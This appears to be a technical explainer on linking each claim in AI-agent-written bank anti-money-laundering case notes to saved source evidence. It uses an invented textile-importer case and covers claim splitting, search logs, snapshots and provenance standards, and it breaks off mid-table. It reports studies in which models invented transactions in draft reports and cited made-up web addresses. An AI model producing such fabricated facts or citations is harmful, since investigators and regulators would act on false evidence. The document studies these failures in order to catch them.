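# Linking every claim in agent-written case notes to its source evidence

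## Case notes, their sources and the errors a citation should expose

A case note is a bank's record of one investigation into possible financial crime. It covers what set off the alert and what the investigator found and concluded. Many investigations concern money laundering, which means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income. In the United States, rules under the Bank Secrecy Act require banks to watch for it. A bank that suspects it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A SAR includes a free-text narrative, which staff often draft from the case note.

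Banks have begun to hand much of this research and writing to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which databases to query, reads the results and writes up the findings. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported one Omaha bank's statement that agents halve its research time. The person who reviews the note did none of the research and so cannot remember where a figure came from. A link from each statement to its evidence lets that person check it.

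### From alert to report

*Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the examiner manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of US bank regulators, describes the usual sequence of an investigation. It can start with a bank employee who notices something odd, a request from law enforcement, or software that monitors transactions. One common filter picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Banks must report cash of more than $10,000 in a business day, and some customers split their deposits to stay below that threshold. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even when the money was obtained legally. The Treasury is considering higher thresholds for both cash reports and suspicious activity reports (SARs), according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

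An alert proves very little, because an inheritance or a house sale can trigger the same filters as a crime, so someone has to sort the alerts first. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, give this step three outcomes: dismiss the alert, keep monitoring the customer, or escalate to a full investigation. If the alert is escalated, an investigator checks the bank's account systems and customer files, searches the news and other outside sources, and writes down conclusions and a recommendation on whether to file a SAR. Another person with the authority to decide, or a committee, makes the final decision.

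eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (31 CFR 1020.320) requires a bank to file a report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money is criminal, that the customer designed the transaction to evade reporting, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank has 30 days to file, or up to 60 if it has no suspect at first. FFIEC notes that this period starts once a review has given the bank grounds for suspicion, not at the alert, so the dates in a case note are themselves important.

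Many investigations end without a SAR, and banks have no duty to document a decision not to file. FinCEN (2025) confirmed this in answers issued jointly with four other regulators, and added that a short statement will usually be enough for banks that choose to document the decision. This supersedes the older advice in the examiners' manual. Agents make it easy to write three pages where three lines would do, and somebody has to check every extra sentence.

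### What the agent does

OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives a small anti-money-laundering (AML) example of how agents, ordinary code and a human reviewer can divide the work. An invented customer, an importer, deposits $9,200, $9,500 and $9,800 in cash on one day and then wires $28,200 abroad. The agent has read-only tools that return the customer's profile, list the transactions with their identifiers, and run fixed code that checks for the cash pattern and calculates the totals. It copies the identifiers and totals into a structured finding, lists missing information and suggests next steps. Ordinary code then recalculates the figures, and a human reviewer approves or rejects the analysis. A second agent may draft the narrative for a suspicious activity report (SAR) only after the reviewer approves, and neither agent can file anything.

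Larger designs split the work further. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a first layer turns raw alert data into structured summaries. Another component estimates which type of crime the case resembles, and a planning agent uses that estimate to choose which specialist agents to start, such as one for the speed and volume of payments or one for high-risk countries. A separate agent fetches news and sanctions lists from outside the bank. A drafting agent combines all of this into a narrative, a checking agent compares the draft with the regulatory requirements, and a human investigator edits the result. Commercial products do similar work. In *Red Flag Investigation*, Oracle describes its own product, in which an agent analyses case data, transaction histories and prior cases, then writes the narrative.

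Evidence can be lost at any hand-off in such a chain. If the drafting agent receives a summary that reads "frequent large cash deposits", with no list of the deposits, it can't cite the specific transactions. Every summary, from the first onward, therefore has to include the identifiers of its source records.

A reviewer also cannot assume that a fluent draft contains only what is in the case file. When Naik and colleagues gave raw case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, the drafts for simple cases were coherent. In cases with several subjects and long transaction histories, the models invented interactions and transactions, even when explicitly told to add nothing. Checking and correcting the drafts used up all the time that drafting had saved. Those models are long superseded, and their error rates don't indicate how often current models make errors. The difficulty of checking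 is more lasting, because a reviewer without citations has to search the whole file to verify a single sentence.

### Who reads the note, and what the law asks for

The decision maker reads the case notes first and may have no other view of the case. Bank examiners may read them later because, according to FFIEC, they may review individual SAR decisions to test whether the bank's process works. If the bank files a SAR, law enforcement investigators read the narrative and need specific details. Under FFIEC's guidance on SAR quality, the narrative should give individual dates and amounts where possible, not only a total. Where cash deposits that look structured match outgoing transfers, it should also give the dates, destinations, amounts, accounts and beneficiaries of those transfers. A good narrative therefore contains many details that an agent could get wrong.

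A less obvious use of case notes is as evidence in later investigations. Torres and colleagues include prior internal cases among the evidence an agent may retrieve, and Oracle's agent reads them too. An error in one note can therefore be cited as evidence in a later one.

US law already requires a link between a SAR and its evidence, though a loose one. Under paragraph (d) of the filing rule (eCFR text as of 7 August 2026), a bank must keep each SAR and its supporting documentation for five years from filing. It must identify the documentation and maintain it as such, and the law treats it as filed with the SAR. FinCEN, law enforcement agencies and the bank's examiners can obtain it on request. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Supporting Documentation* (2007) defines supporting documentation as all documents or records that assisted the bank in deciding that the activity required a SAR,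 which is broad enough to include the case note itself. The bank must identify these records when it files the SAR rather than waiting for a request.

The duty to keep supporting documents applies to the report as a whole. FinCEN lists a single file folder as an acceptable way to keep them, so a 400-page folder can satisfy the rule without showing which page supports which sentence. Linking each statement to its own evidence goes beyond what the rule requires, but it also makes the rule easier to follow, because a bank that has recorded the source of every statement has most of its list of supporting documents by the time it files.

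### The Marlow case

The example from here on is an invented case. Marlow Fabrics LLC is a textile importer in Florida. An alert on its cash deposits leads to an investigation, and an agent writes a note with six statements.

| | Statement in the note | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| A | The state registry has listed David Chen as manager since 2019. | Company registry |
| B | From 3 to 19 March 2026 the account received 14 cash deposits totalling $131,600, each under $10,000. | Fourteen transaction rows and a sum |
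| C | On 20 March Marlow wired $128,000, or 97% of that cash, to Orient Weave Trading in Dubai. | One wire record and a division |
| D | A court convicted Chen of tax fraud in 2017. | Court record |
| E | The search found no sanctions match. | Log of the search |
| F | The activity does not fit the stated business. | Customer file, read against B and C |

These source records differ in what they can establish. The core banking system, the bank's own ledger, has a row for each transaction with its date, amount, channel and account. It is the best evidence of what moved through the account, but it doesn't record why. The customer file holds what the bank gathered when it opened the account and has added since, such as the nature of the business, its owners and its expected activity. For F, it shows what Marlow told the bank it would do, which may differ from what Marlow does. A company registry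 is public and official, but much of it is what companies have filed about themselves.

Sanctions lists name people and organisations that a bank may not deal with. No list records that Marlow is absent from it, so the evidence for E has to be a log of which names the agent searched, in which lists and on what date.

News and court records usually enter a case through a name search. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that does this for news. It searches the web for a person, retrieves the relevant documents and computes a risk score from them. A court record is a more authoritative source than a newspaper on what a defendant did, but it may be no more informative about whether that defendant is the bank's customer.

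Much of the case for filing on Marlow depends on F. FinCEN states explicitly that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR; the bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the cash report. F provides that reason, and D makes it more persuasive, because a manager with a conviction for tax fraud looks like someone who might hide cash. A reader who was undecided after B and C could easily decide to file because of D.

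### Claims, citations and support

A claim is the smallest statement in a note that can be true or false by itself. Statement C contains several claims: the date, the amount, the recipient, the city and the percentage. Any one of them could be wrong while the rest were right. A citation links a claim to one or more source records and identifies the exact row or span of text. A reader can check statement B using the identifiers of the fourteen deposits, but "core banking system" is too vague to help.

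A source record supports a claim if someone reading only that record could confirm the claim. This test is stricter than checking that the citation leads to a real record. To demonstrate this, the code in OpenAI's example takes a correct finding and changes the cash total from $28,500 to $50,000, but leaves the transaction identifiers unchanged. Every identifier still leads to a real deposit in the right case, but the claim is now false. A check that only confirmed that the cited records exist would accept the false claim. The example's validator rejects the claim because it recalculates the total from the deposits.

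Evidence can support what a claim states but contradict what it seems to imply. The 14 rows support B, but a reader may well take "each under $10,000" to mean that no cash report was due, which the rows contradict. The reporting threshold applies to the total for a business day. The period from 3 to 19 March 2026 has only 13 weekdays, so at least two of the 14 deposits must count towards the same business day, and any two of them total more than $11,600. The bank would therefore ordinarily have owed at least one cash report.

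No row contains the total in B or the 97% in C. For figures like these, the reviewer needs lineage, the recorded path from a claim back through queries and transformations to the original rows. For B, the path runs from $131,600 to the sum that produced it, then to the query for cash credits to Marlow's account between two dates, and finally to the fourteen deposits the query returned.

### Fabrication and misattribution

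A fabrication is a claim that no source record contains or implies, and it is the kind of error that citations expose best. Suppose the agent had added that Chen told a branch employee the cash came from a trade fair, and no such conversation was on file. The agent would have to either leave the claim uncited or cite a record that does not mention the conversation. A reviewer who looks will see the problem in either case, often within seconds.

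A misattribution is a real fact tied to the wrong source, person, company, account or period. Whether a citation exposes the error depends on what the record contains. If the wire in C had left another customer's account, the row would show that account's number, and a reviewer who opened it could catch the mistake.

Statement D is a misattribution that is harder to catch. A court did convict a David Chen of tax fraud in 2017, but he is a different David Chen, with no connection to Marlow. The citation opens a genuine court record in which the name, offence and year all match the note. By the strict definition, the record does not support D, because the record alone does not show that this defendant manages a textile importer in Florida. But a reviewer who compares the sentence with the record will find every word of it there, and is likely to approve it.

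If D then goes into a SAR, the error is hard to undo. Under the confidentiality paragraph in eCFR, the bank may not tell the people involved that it has reported them, so Marlow's manager would have no occasion to point out that the bank has the wrong man. Someone has to catch the mistake before filing, and the court record alone is not enough to reveal it. The note needs an identity link, which is a separate claim that the David Chen in the court record is the David Chen in the registry, supported by its own evidence, such as a matching date of birth.

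## Deciding which statements need a source

The identity link missing from statement D is easy to overlook because the agent wrote only "Chen". The gap becomes obvious when someone writes the sentence in full, as "David Chen, the manager of Marlow Fabrics, has a 2017 conviction for tax fraud", and looks for a record that confirms all of it. Much of the work of splitting a note into claims is rewriting sentences in full like this.

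### Splitting sentences into claims

The methods come from research on checking facts in long AI-written answers, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) gives a short history of them. FActScore split biographies into statements that each contain one piece of information. SAFE added a step that resolves vague references, and VeriScore extracted only verifiable statements. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research, 2025) introduced Claimify, which also tests each sentence for ambiguity.

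Claimify gives a language model one sentence at a time, with the surrounding text as context. The model first removes anything that evidence couldn't prove or disprove, such as an opinion. It then looks for wording with more than one possible meaning and decides whether the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims that make sense alone, with square brackets around words it has inferred so that a reviewer can see the agent didn't write them. For statement E, the result might be "The search [of sanctions lists, for Marlow Fabrics LLC] found no match".

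Statement C is ambiguous in this way. "Marlow wired $128,000, or 97% of that cash" could mean that the amount wired equals 97% of the amount deposited, which arithmetic can check. It could also mean that Marlow wired the deposited cash itself, which a wire record can't establish if the account held other money. When Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops all of it, including any clear parts. That is reasonable for fact-checking if skipping a sentence is better than misjudging it. In a case note, though, the decision maker would still read the sentence, and it would have no source. The agent should rewrite it instead, here as "an amount equal to 97% of the cash deposited".

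Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify with GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The source sentence and its context implied 99.0% of the claims it extracted. Its decisions about whether a sentence contained a factual claim matched those of human annotators in 91.8% of cases, but it captured only 87.6% of the verifiable details.

They also tested whether claims had lost context that mattered. For each claim, they wrote a second version with all the missing context restored, then searched for evidence for both. About 80% of claims passed. For another 7 to 8%, the search found support for both versions, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. One example is "Miller has been described as an architect", from a sentence about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. A search could confirm it with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. This is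 the David Chen error again, caused here by the splitting alone.

Newer models miss fewer claims. In *Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from peer reviews, GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 on F1, a measure that combines missed and wrong claims, compared with 0.707 for a small open model. Most of the gap came from claims the small model missed. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), at Oxford and JPMorgan AI Research, tried to preserve the connections between claims. Their model identifies relations such as cause, time order and negation before it splits a sentence. Without that step, it could split "the deposits stopped after the branch asked about them" into two true claims and lose the connection between them.

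### Five types of claim

Different types of claim need different evidence. A reader can check a copied fact directly against the record it came from. A computed claim needs the underlying rows and a calculation. An identity link needs details that match across two records, a claim that something is absent needs the log of a search, and a judgment needs the facts it rests on. The type also affects who or what can check the claim. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) files each claim with an evidence type and an exact location in the source. Code compares exact values, and a separate model call judges claims that need interpretation.

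The six Marlow statements split into 14 claims:

| | Claim | Type | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The state registry lists David Chen as manager of Marlow Fabrics LLC. | Copied fact | Registry entry |
| A2 | It has done so since 2019. | Copied fact | Dated filings in the registry |
| A3 | The Marlow Fabrics LLC in the registry is the bank's customer. | Identity link | Same registration number in the registry and the customer file |
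| B1 | Marlow's account received 14 cash deposits from 3 to 19 March 2026. | Computed claim | The query and every row it returned |
| B2 | The deposits total $131,600. | Computed claim | The same rows and the sum |
| B3 | Each deposit was under $10,000. | Computed claim | The same rows and the largest amount |
| C1 | On 20 March 2026 Marlow wired $128,000 to Orient Weave Trading in Dubai. | Copied fact | Wire record |
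| C2 | That amount equals 97% of the cash deposited. | Computed claim | Wire record, the total in B2 and the division |
| D1 | A court convicted a man named David Chen of tax fraud in 2017. | Copied fact | Court record |
| D2 | He is the David Chen who manages Marlow. | Identity link | A match on more than the name, such as date of birth |
| E1 | A search of named lists found no match for named parties. | Absence | Search log |
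| F1 | Marlow told the bank that it imports textiles, and what account activity to expect. | Copied fact | Customer file |
| F2 | The cash deposits do not fit that business. | Judgment | F1 and B1 to B3, with the inference marked |
| F3 | The wire does not fit that business. | Judgment | F1 and C1, with the inference marked |

Strictly, C1 is four claims (date, amount, recipient and city), which share a row because one wire record settles them all.

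### What a search log has to show

An empty search result is evidence only about the query that was run, a point *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) makes about agent logs. E1 can therefore claim only what the log shows. Besides the names, lists and date, the log needs to include the version of each list, the time of the search and how similar a name had to be to count as a match. If the agent searched only for "Marlow Fabrics LLC", the log supports E1 for that company but not for Chen or Orient Weave Trading. A search on 20 March would also miss a name added to the list on 25 March.

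The search also has to be complete. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes software that accepts an absence only after a review of every page in the supplied record. Even then, it treats whether the record captured everything as a separate question. Agents can easily mistake a partial result for a full one. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight when two reservations matched the name. When the search tool returned only the first match and gave no sign of a second, the three newest models (Claude Opus 5.5 among them) acted on it in at least 93% of runs. When the tool returned one match and a count of two, they never did, though 23 of 36 earlier agents still acted in more than half of their runs. A search log should therefore show how many records matched and whether the tool returned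 them all.

The same requirement applies to claims that imply an absence without stating it. For example, B1's count of 14 deposits implies that there was no fifteenth. Fourteen genuine rows cannot confirm this if the query stopped at a page limit.

The search tool should write the log itself. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a finding that a record written only by the party under audit cannot establish that the party left nothing out. An agent's statement "I searched the sanctions lists" is such a record. If the log is missing, the verdict should be that nobody can tell whether the search was run. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through a similar case, in which no surviving record shows approval for an email and a server log was lost in a storage migration. It classes the claim as undecidable, because approval may have been given even though no record of it survives, and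 reports the lost log separately as a problem. For Marlow, the agent can easily run the search again and put the new date in the note.

### Citing the premises of a judgment

No record states that Marlow's activity doesn't fit its business, and tools built for other purposes tend to leave such statements without evidence. Claimify's first stage could discard F2 and F3 as unverifiable. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which generates grading criteria for research agents, attaches supporting documents to factual criteria but not to criteria about reasoning. A bank needs evidence for a statement as important as F, even though it is a matter of reasoning.

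When an agent records a judgment, it should cite the facts behind it and identify the conclusion as an inference: "Marlow told the bank that it imports textiles (F1). Marlow deposited $131,600 in cash in 17 days (B1, B2). The agent infers that the deposits do not fit the business." A reviewer can then accept both facts but reject the inference, perhaps because Marlow also sells fabric at street markets.

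Listing the premises also shows that the original statement F combined a strong judgment with a weak one. Large cash deposits are unusual for many importers, but importers routinely pay trading companies abroad. F3 would need evidence beyond F1 and C1, such as the lack of any invoice from Orient Weave.

A factual sentence can also contain a judgment, which may be wrong even when every premise is cited. In "Marlow kept each deposit under $10,000 to avoid a report", the rows confirm the amounts, but the motive is an inference.

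### How finely to split

Fine splitting exposes partial support. If C1 and C2 stay together, a citation to the wire record can make the whole sentence look sourced, although that record contains no 97%. The results of Magomere and colleagues suggest that both extremes do badly. They compared methods of splitting text before an automatic check, scoring each by macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported text equal weight:

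| Method | Average claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.92 | 65.51% |
| Their own | 8.14 | 71.75% |
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.91% |

On one set of long answers, DyDecomp, the method with the coarsest claims, caught 8% of the unsupported answers, while the paper's own method caught 50%. The methods also differed in their models and training, so the granularity of the claims explains only part of the gap.

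Splitting statements also adds checking time. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) counted the units that several methods verify in responses averaging 465 words. SAFE produced about 94 per response and VeriScore about 34. The paper's own method, which checks simple sentences whole and splits only complex ones, needed 17.5 and scored slightly higher than either. At half a minute per unit, a human reviewer would need 47 minutes for the SAFE version and about 9 for the *ElementCheck* version.

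Small claims can also lose their context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". Making the population figure a separate claim drops the date and the exclusion, but if everything stays in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. *TriQua* therefore splits the sentence into a core fact and separate qualifiers, so that a checker can mark the year as wrong and the rest as right. C1 fits this format well, with the $128,000 wire as the core and its date, recipient and city as qualifiers.

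Splitting a claim doesn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate, however. When Liu and colleagues tested short claims with the evidence supplied, checking each claim whole gave the best overall scores. It scored 87.6% with one model, against 83.5% for their own method, and 86.2% with a larger model, against 85.9%. The better reason to split a case note is to attach the right record to each part and see which part fails. This suggests splitting the note where the evidence changes. The wire's four details can share a citation because they come from the same record, but the 97% needs its own.

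### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the number of claims that have a citation divided by the number that need one. (Metropolitansky and Larson use "coverage" to mean the share of a text's verifiable content that the extracted claims capture.) The denominator depends on how we decide which statements need a source, and the published tests disagree. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that write research reports, combines two of these tests. One prompt exempts previews, transitions, summaries of earlier information, and inferences from it. The other sorts sentences by where their citations appear. It exempts common knowledge and structural remarks but requires evidence for a report's conclusions and findings.

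For a case note, the second test is safer. The summary at the top may be the only part a decision maker reads closely, and an agent can miscopy a total into it from the body. A summary sentence needs no new source, but it should point to the claims it repeats. Headings and transitions need no source. General rules, such as the $10,000 reporting threshold, need one only if the conclusion depends on their exact terms.

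Suppose the agent cites the registry for A, the deposit rows for B, the wire record for C, the court record for D and the customer file for F, but cites nothing for E. Five of the six sentences (83%) have a citation. But six claims (A3, C2, D2, E1, F2 and F3) have no source, so coverage by claim is 8 of 14, or 57%. Counting the wire's four details separately would raise it to 11 of 17, or 65%, without adding any evidence to the note. A bank that wants to compare coverage between notes therefore has to set a consistent rule for splitting sentences into claims first.

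Coverage measures only whether a citation exists. Hirsch and colleagues also report citation recall, a stricter measure that requires the cited source to support the sentence. The three systems they tested scored 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% on recall, and the lowest-scoring system ran entirely on a small open model.

Coverage is calculated only from the claims that the extractor finds. At Claimify's measured rate of one missed detail in eight, a note could therefore reach 100% coverage with those details unsourced. *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for checking answers about scientific papers, uses a model to copy out the exact words that express each claim, so that the interface can highlight them. Doing the same for case notes would help, because software could then highlight any text that no claim accounts for.

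## Saving the evidence the agent saw

Suppose Marlow Fabrics replaces David Chen as manager in May 2026. An examiner who checks statement A against the state registry in June will find a different name, so the note will look wrong even though it was right in March. A citation that points only to a live source can fail this way even if nobody edits the note.

### How sources change

Marlow's other sources can change too. The publisher of a sanctions list replaces each version with the next, so the version the agent searched in March may no longer be online in June. If the bank reverses a deposit that a teller entered on the wrong account, the query behind statement B will return 13 deposits instead of 14.

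Court and news pages can disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. It also cites a study in which over 70% of links in the Harvard Law Review no longer led to the original content. Many links could break within the five years that a bank must keep a SAR's supporting documents.

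Repeating the agent's search may not recover what it saw, even if no document has changed. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the company PromptOwl, repeated 50 queries over a collection of 1,060 artificial documents. Keyword search returned the same documents every time, but a search by meaning, with settings typical of commercial systems, returned varying sets for 80% of the queries. The mean overlap between sets was 61% (documents in both sets divided by documents in either). An agent that searches old case notes by meaning could have the same problem, so the bank needs to save the results when the agent gets them.

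### What to save with each source record

For the registry entry behind statement A, the saved record might look like this:

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | Marlow's registration number and the registry's document number | Finds the entry again if its web address changes |
| Exact row or text span | The line that names Chen as manager | Saves the reviewer from searching the page |
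| Retrieval time | 24 March 2026, 10:42 | Shows when the agent read it |
| Date for which the data held | Annual report filed on 12 January 2026 | Shows how old the information was |
| Cryptographic hash | A fingerprint of the saved file | Reveals later changes to the copy |
| Tool call | Registry lookup, with the exact search terms | Shows how the agent obtained the entry |

The two dates support different claims. If Chen left in February and Marlow had not yet told the registry, a lookup on 24 March would still return Chen's name. The record would show that the registry listed Chen on 24 March, but not that Chen was still the manager that day. For a sanctions list, the second date is the publication date of the version the agent searched.

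A cryptographic hash is a short string that code calculates from a file. Changing one character produces a different hash, so a reviewer can recalculate the hash to check that the saved copy hasn't changed. But a matching hash doesn't show that the copy was accurate when it was saved, and someone who can edit the file may be able to replace the hash as well. *ContextNest* makes this harder by chaining the hashes. Each document version gets a hash that covers its content, author, time and version number and links it to the previous version, so a change to an old version breaks the chain. If the bank also keeps the latest hash in a separate system, nobody can rewrite the whole chain unnoticed.

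Few agent systems seem to have a way to detect changes to their records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, found no mention of signatures or other such safeguards in the descriptions of the recording systems it compared.

The survey also grades links by where they come from. The software that runs the agent can record a link as it happens, a person or model can infer one afterwards, or the agent can declare one. A citation that the model writes is a declaration, which Wang and colleagues consider the weakest kind of link. So, as with search logs, the tool itself should save each result and give it an identifier before the model sees it.

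The tool should save everything it retrieves, whether or not the agent later cites it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced the claims in chatbot answers back to the pages the chatbots had found. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer never cited. A bank that saved only the cited pages would lose the evidence for claims like these.

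### Live pointers and snapshots

A live pointer leads to the system of record, the database that holds the official version. A snapshot is a dated copy of what the agent saw. The bank needs both for a case note, as the reversed deposit shows. A reviewer with only the pointer finds 13 deposits and may conclude that the agent invented one, while a reviewer with only the snapshot finds 14 and never learns of the reversal. With both, the reviewer can see that the agent copied the records correctly and that someone needs to update the note.

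Each snapshot is a privacy risk because it creates another copy of personal data. A full account statement may include payments to people who have nothing to do with the case, so it is better to copy only the 14 deposits from statement B. But cropping can remove important information. If the agent saves only the line of the court record that reports the conviction, it may lose the defendant's date of birth, which could show that the record is about a different David Chen. For a document like this, the bank should save the whole page and mark the relevant line.

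Storage is a smaller concern. Transaction rows and text take up very little space, though scanned documents and images of web pages take more.

With a live pointer, the source system checks each reader's permissions, but an examiner without an account there can't open the record. Anyone who can open the case file can read a snapshot, unless the bank restricts it separately. If only some staff may see a source record, the same limits should apply to its snapshot.

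### Recording the path from source to claim

The bank also needs to record how each claim connects to its snapshots, preferably in a format that other software can read. *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, describes one with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a claim. An activity, such as a lookup, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened, so the term covers the bank as well as its AI agent.

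For statement A, with its claims A1 (Chen is listed as manager), A2 (since 2019) and A3 (the company is the bank's customer), the main links in the PROV record would be:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Claim A1 | wasDerivedFrom | Snapshot 1, the registry entry |
| Claim A2 | wasDerivedFrom | Snapshot 2, the registry's dated filings |
| Claim A3 | wasDerivedFrom | Snapshot 1, the registry entry |
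| Claim A3 | wasDerivedFrom | Snapshot 3, the customer file |
| Snapshot 1 | wasGeneratedBy | Registry lookup, 24 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Registry lookup | used | The live registry entry |
| Registry lookup | wasAssociatedWith | The AI agent |
| The AI agent | actedOnBehalfOf | The bank |

A reviewer can start at a claim and follow the links back in time to the source. Snapshots 2 and 3 would have their own lookups. A3 has two sources because it is an identity link between two records.

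PROV can also represent a source that changes. In one of W3C's examples, the BBC news home page on 3 April 2012 is a different entity from the page on the following day, although the address is the same. The registry entries for March and June can be separate entities in the same way. When Marlow replaces Chen, the bank can record that the March entry has ended, and statement A will still point to that entry.

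W3C's PROV standard has no relation for "supports", as Wang and colleagues point out. A derivation link records only that one thing came from another. Statement D could have a complete PROV record and still describe the wrong David Chen, so a separate check is needed that the evidence supports the statement. PROV predates AI agents, so other projects have extended it to cover them, including *PROV-AGENT* (Souza and colleagues, 2025).

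### Tracing data through the bank's systems

An AI agent might read a copy of the bank's ledger instead of querying the ledger directly. Other programs load this copy into a data warehouse overnight. If the load for 20 March failed, the copy would be missing the wire in statement C, and an agent could truthfully report that it had found no wire.

OpenLineage is a standard for recording such transfers. Its *Object Model* describes datasets, jobs (processes that read or write data) and runs (single executions of a job). Software sends an update when a run starts or finishes. The update can include error messages, the database query and the version of the data, so a reviewer could see that the load had failed. If a database keeps past versions of its data, the bank can save a version number instead of a copy, provided that version remains available for as long as the bank needs it.

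The standard can also trace individual columns. In OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet*, an input is direct if the output value comes from it and indirect if it only affects the result. For the total in statement B, the amount column is a direct input because the query adds up its values. The date and account columns are indirect because the query uses them only to select rows. OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet* covers database views, which have no job of their own to report their sources.

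For a database, however, an OpenLineage dataset is normally a whole table, so the record can show that the total came from the amount column but not which 14 deposits went into it. The bank has to save the deposits' identifiers itself, along with the query.

### Invented and dead web links

A dead link in a case note can mean that the page has disappeared or that the model invented the address. Rao and colleagues tried to measure how often each happens. They collected the answers that ten commercial models and research agents gave to 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and requested every web address in those answers. If an address returned an error or failed to connect, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive had ever saved a copy and as hallucinated if it had not. They did not count pages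 that refused access, since many sites block automated visitors.

Between 5.4% and 18.5% of links were dead, depending on the system, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were apparently invented. Five of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Dead links | Apparently invented | Once existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
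| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Most of that gap comes from Gemini's agent. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the models with ordinary search, perhaps because it cited only pages it had visited, though the researchers could not confirm this.

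In a second test, three models answered expert questions in 32 fields and produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% were dead. The rate varied from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

To correct the links, the researchers wrote urlhealth, a small program that a model can call to check its own citations. It reports whether an address works, is dead but archived, is probably invented, or cannot be classified. The model can then replace the bad ones. On 435 of the expert questions, using urlhealth reduced dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. Urlhealth could not classify 10 to 20% of links, but most such links in a sample from the earlier test led to working sites.

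Newer models invent fewer links. Amani and colleagues applied the same archive test in 2026, and it flagged 1 of 534 links from GPT-5.3-chat, 6 of 4,406 from Grok-4.3 and 121 of 6,790 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. But all 121 of Claude's flagged links came from its search results. A search engine would not normally return a page that never existed, so many of these were probably real pages that the archive had missed. An archive could easily miss a county court page too.

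### Telling a vanished page from an invented one

A bank that saves its own snapshots doesn't have to rely on a public archive. If the tool saves every page it opens, a reviewer can compare the link with the bank's own store:

| The link today | Snapshot in the case file | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Opens, with the same text | Yes | The source has not changed |
| Opens, with different text | Yes | The source has changed since the agent read it |
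| Dead | Yes | The page existed and has vanished |
| Dead | No | The agent never opened the page, which may never have existed |
| Opens | No | The page exists, but the agent cited it without opening it |

The snapshot has to contain the page itself. Some sites return a "page not found" message with the status code for a successful request, and a tool that checks only the status code would save the error message as evidence.

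If a cited address has no snapshot, the agent may have invented it, or the model may have reproduced the address of a real page from its training data. The bank can reject the citation in either case, because the agent did not read the page during the investigation. Ordinary code can do this before a reviewer sees the note by checking each citation against the snapshots in the case file.

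## Ways of making an agent attach citations

Checking a citation against the case file's snapshots shows that the agent opened the page, but not that the page supports the sentence. Whether it does depends partly on when the agent chooses its sources. The agent can cite each source as it writes, write the note first and look for sources afterwards, or select the evidence before writing. Alternatively, ordinary code can produce the factual sentences by filling in values from the records.

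| Design | Errors it prevents | Errors it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing | Pointers to records that don't exist, if code checks them | Uncited sentences; citations that don't support the sentence | Markers interrupt the text |
| Write first, find sources afterwards | Missing citations; claims for which no source turns up | Sources that agree with a claim but played no part in it | A second pass; corrections can disturb the text |
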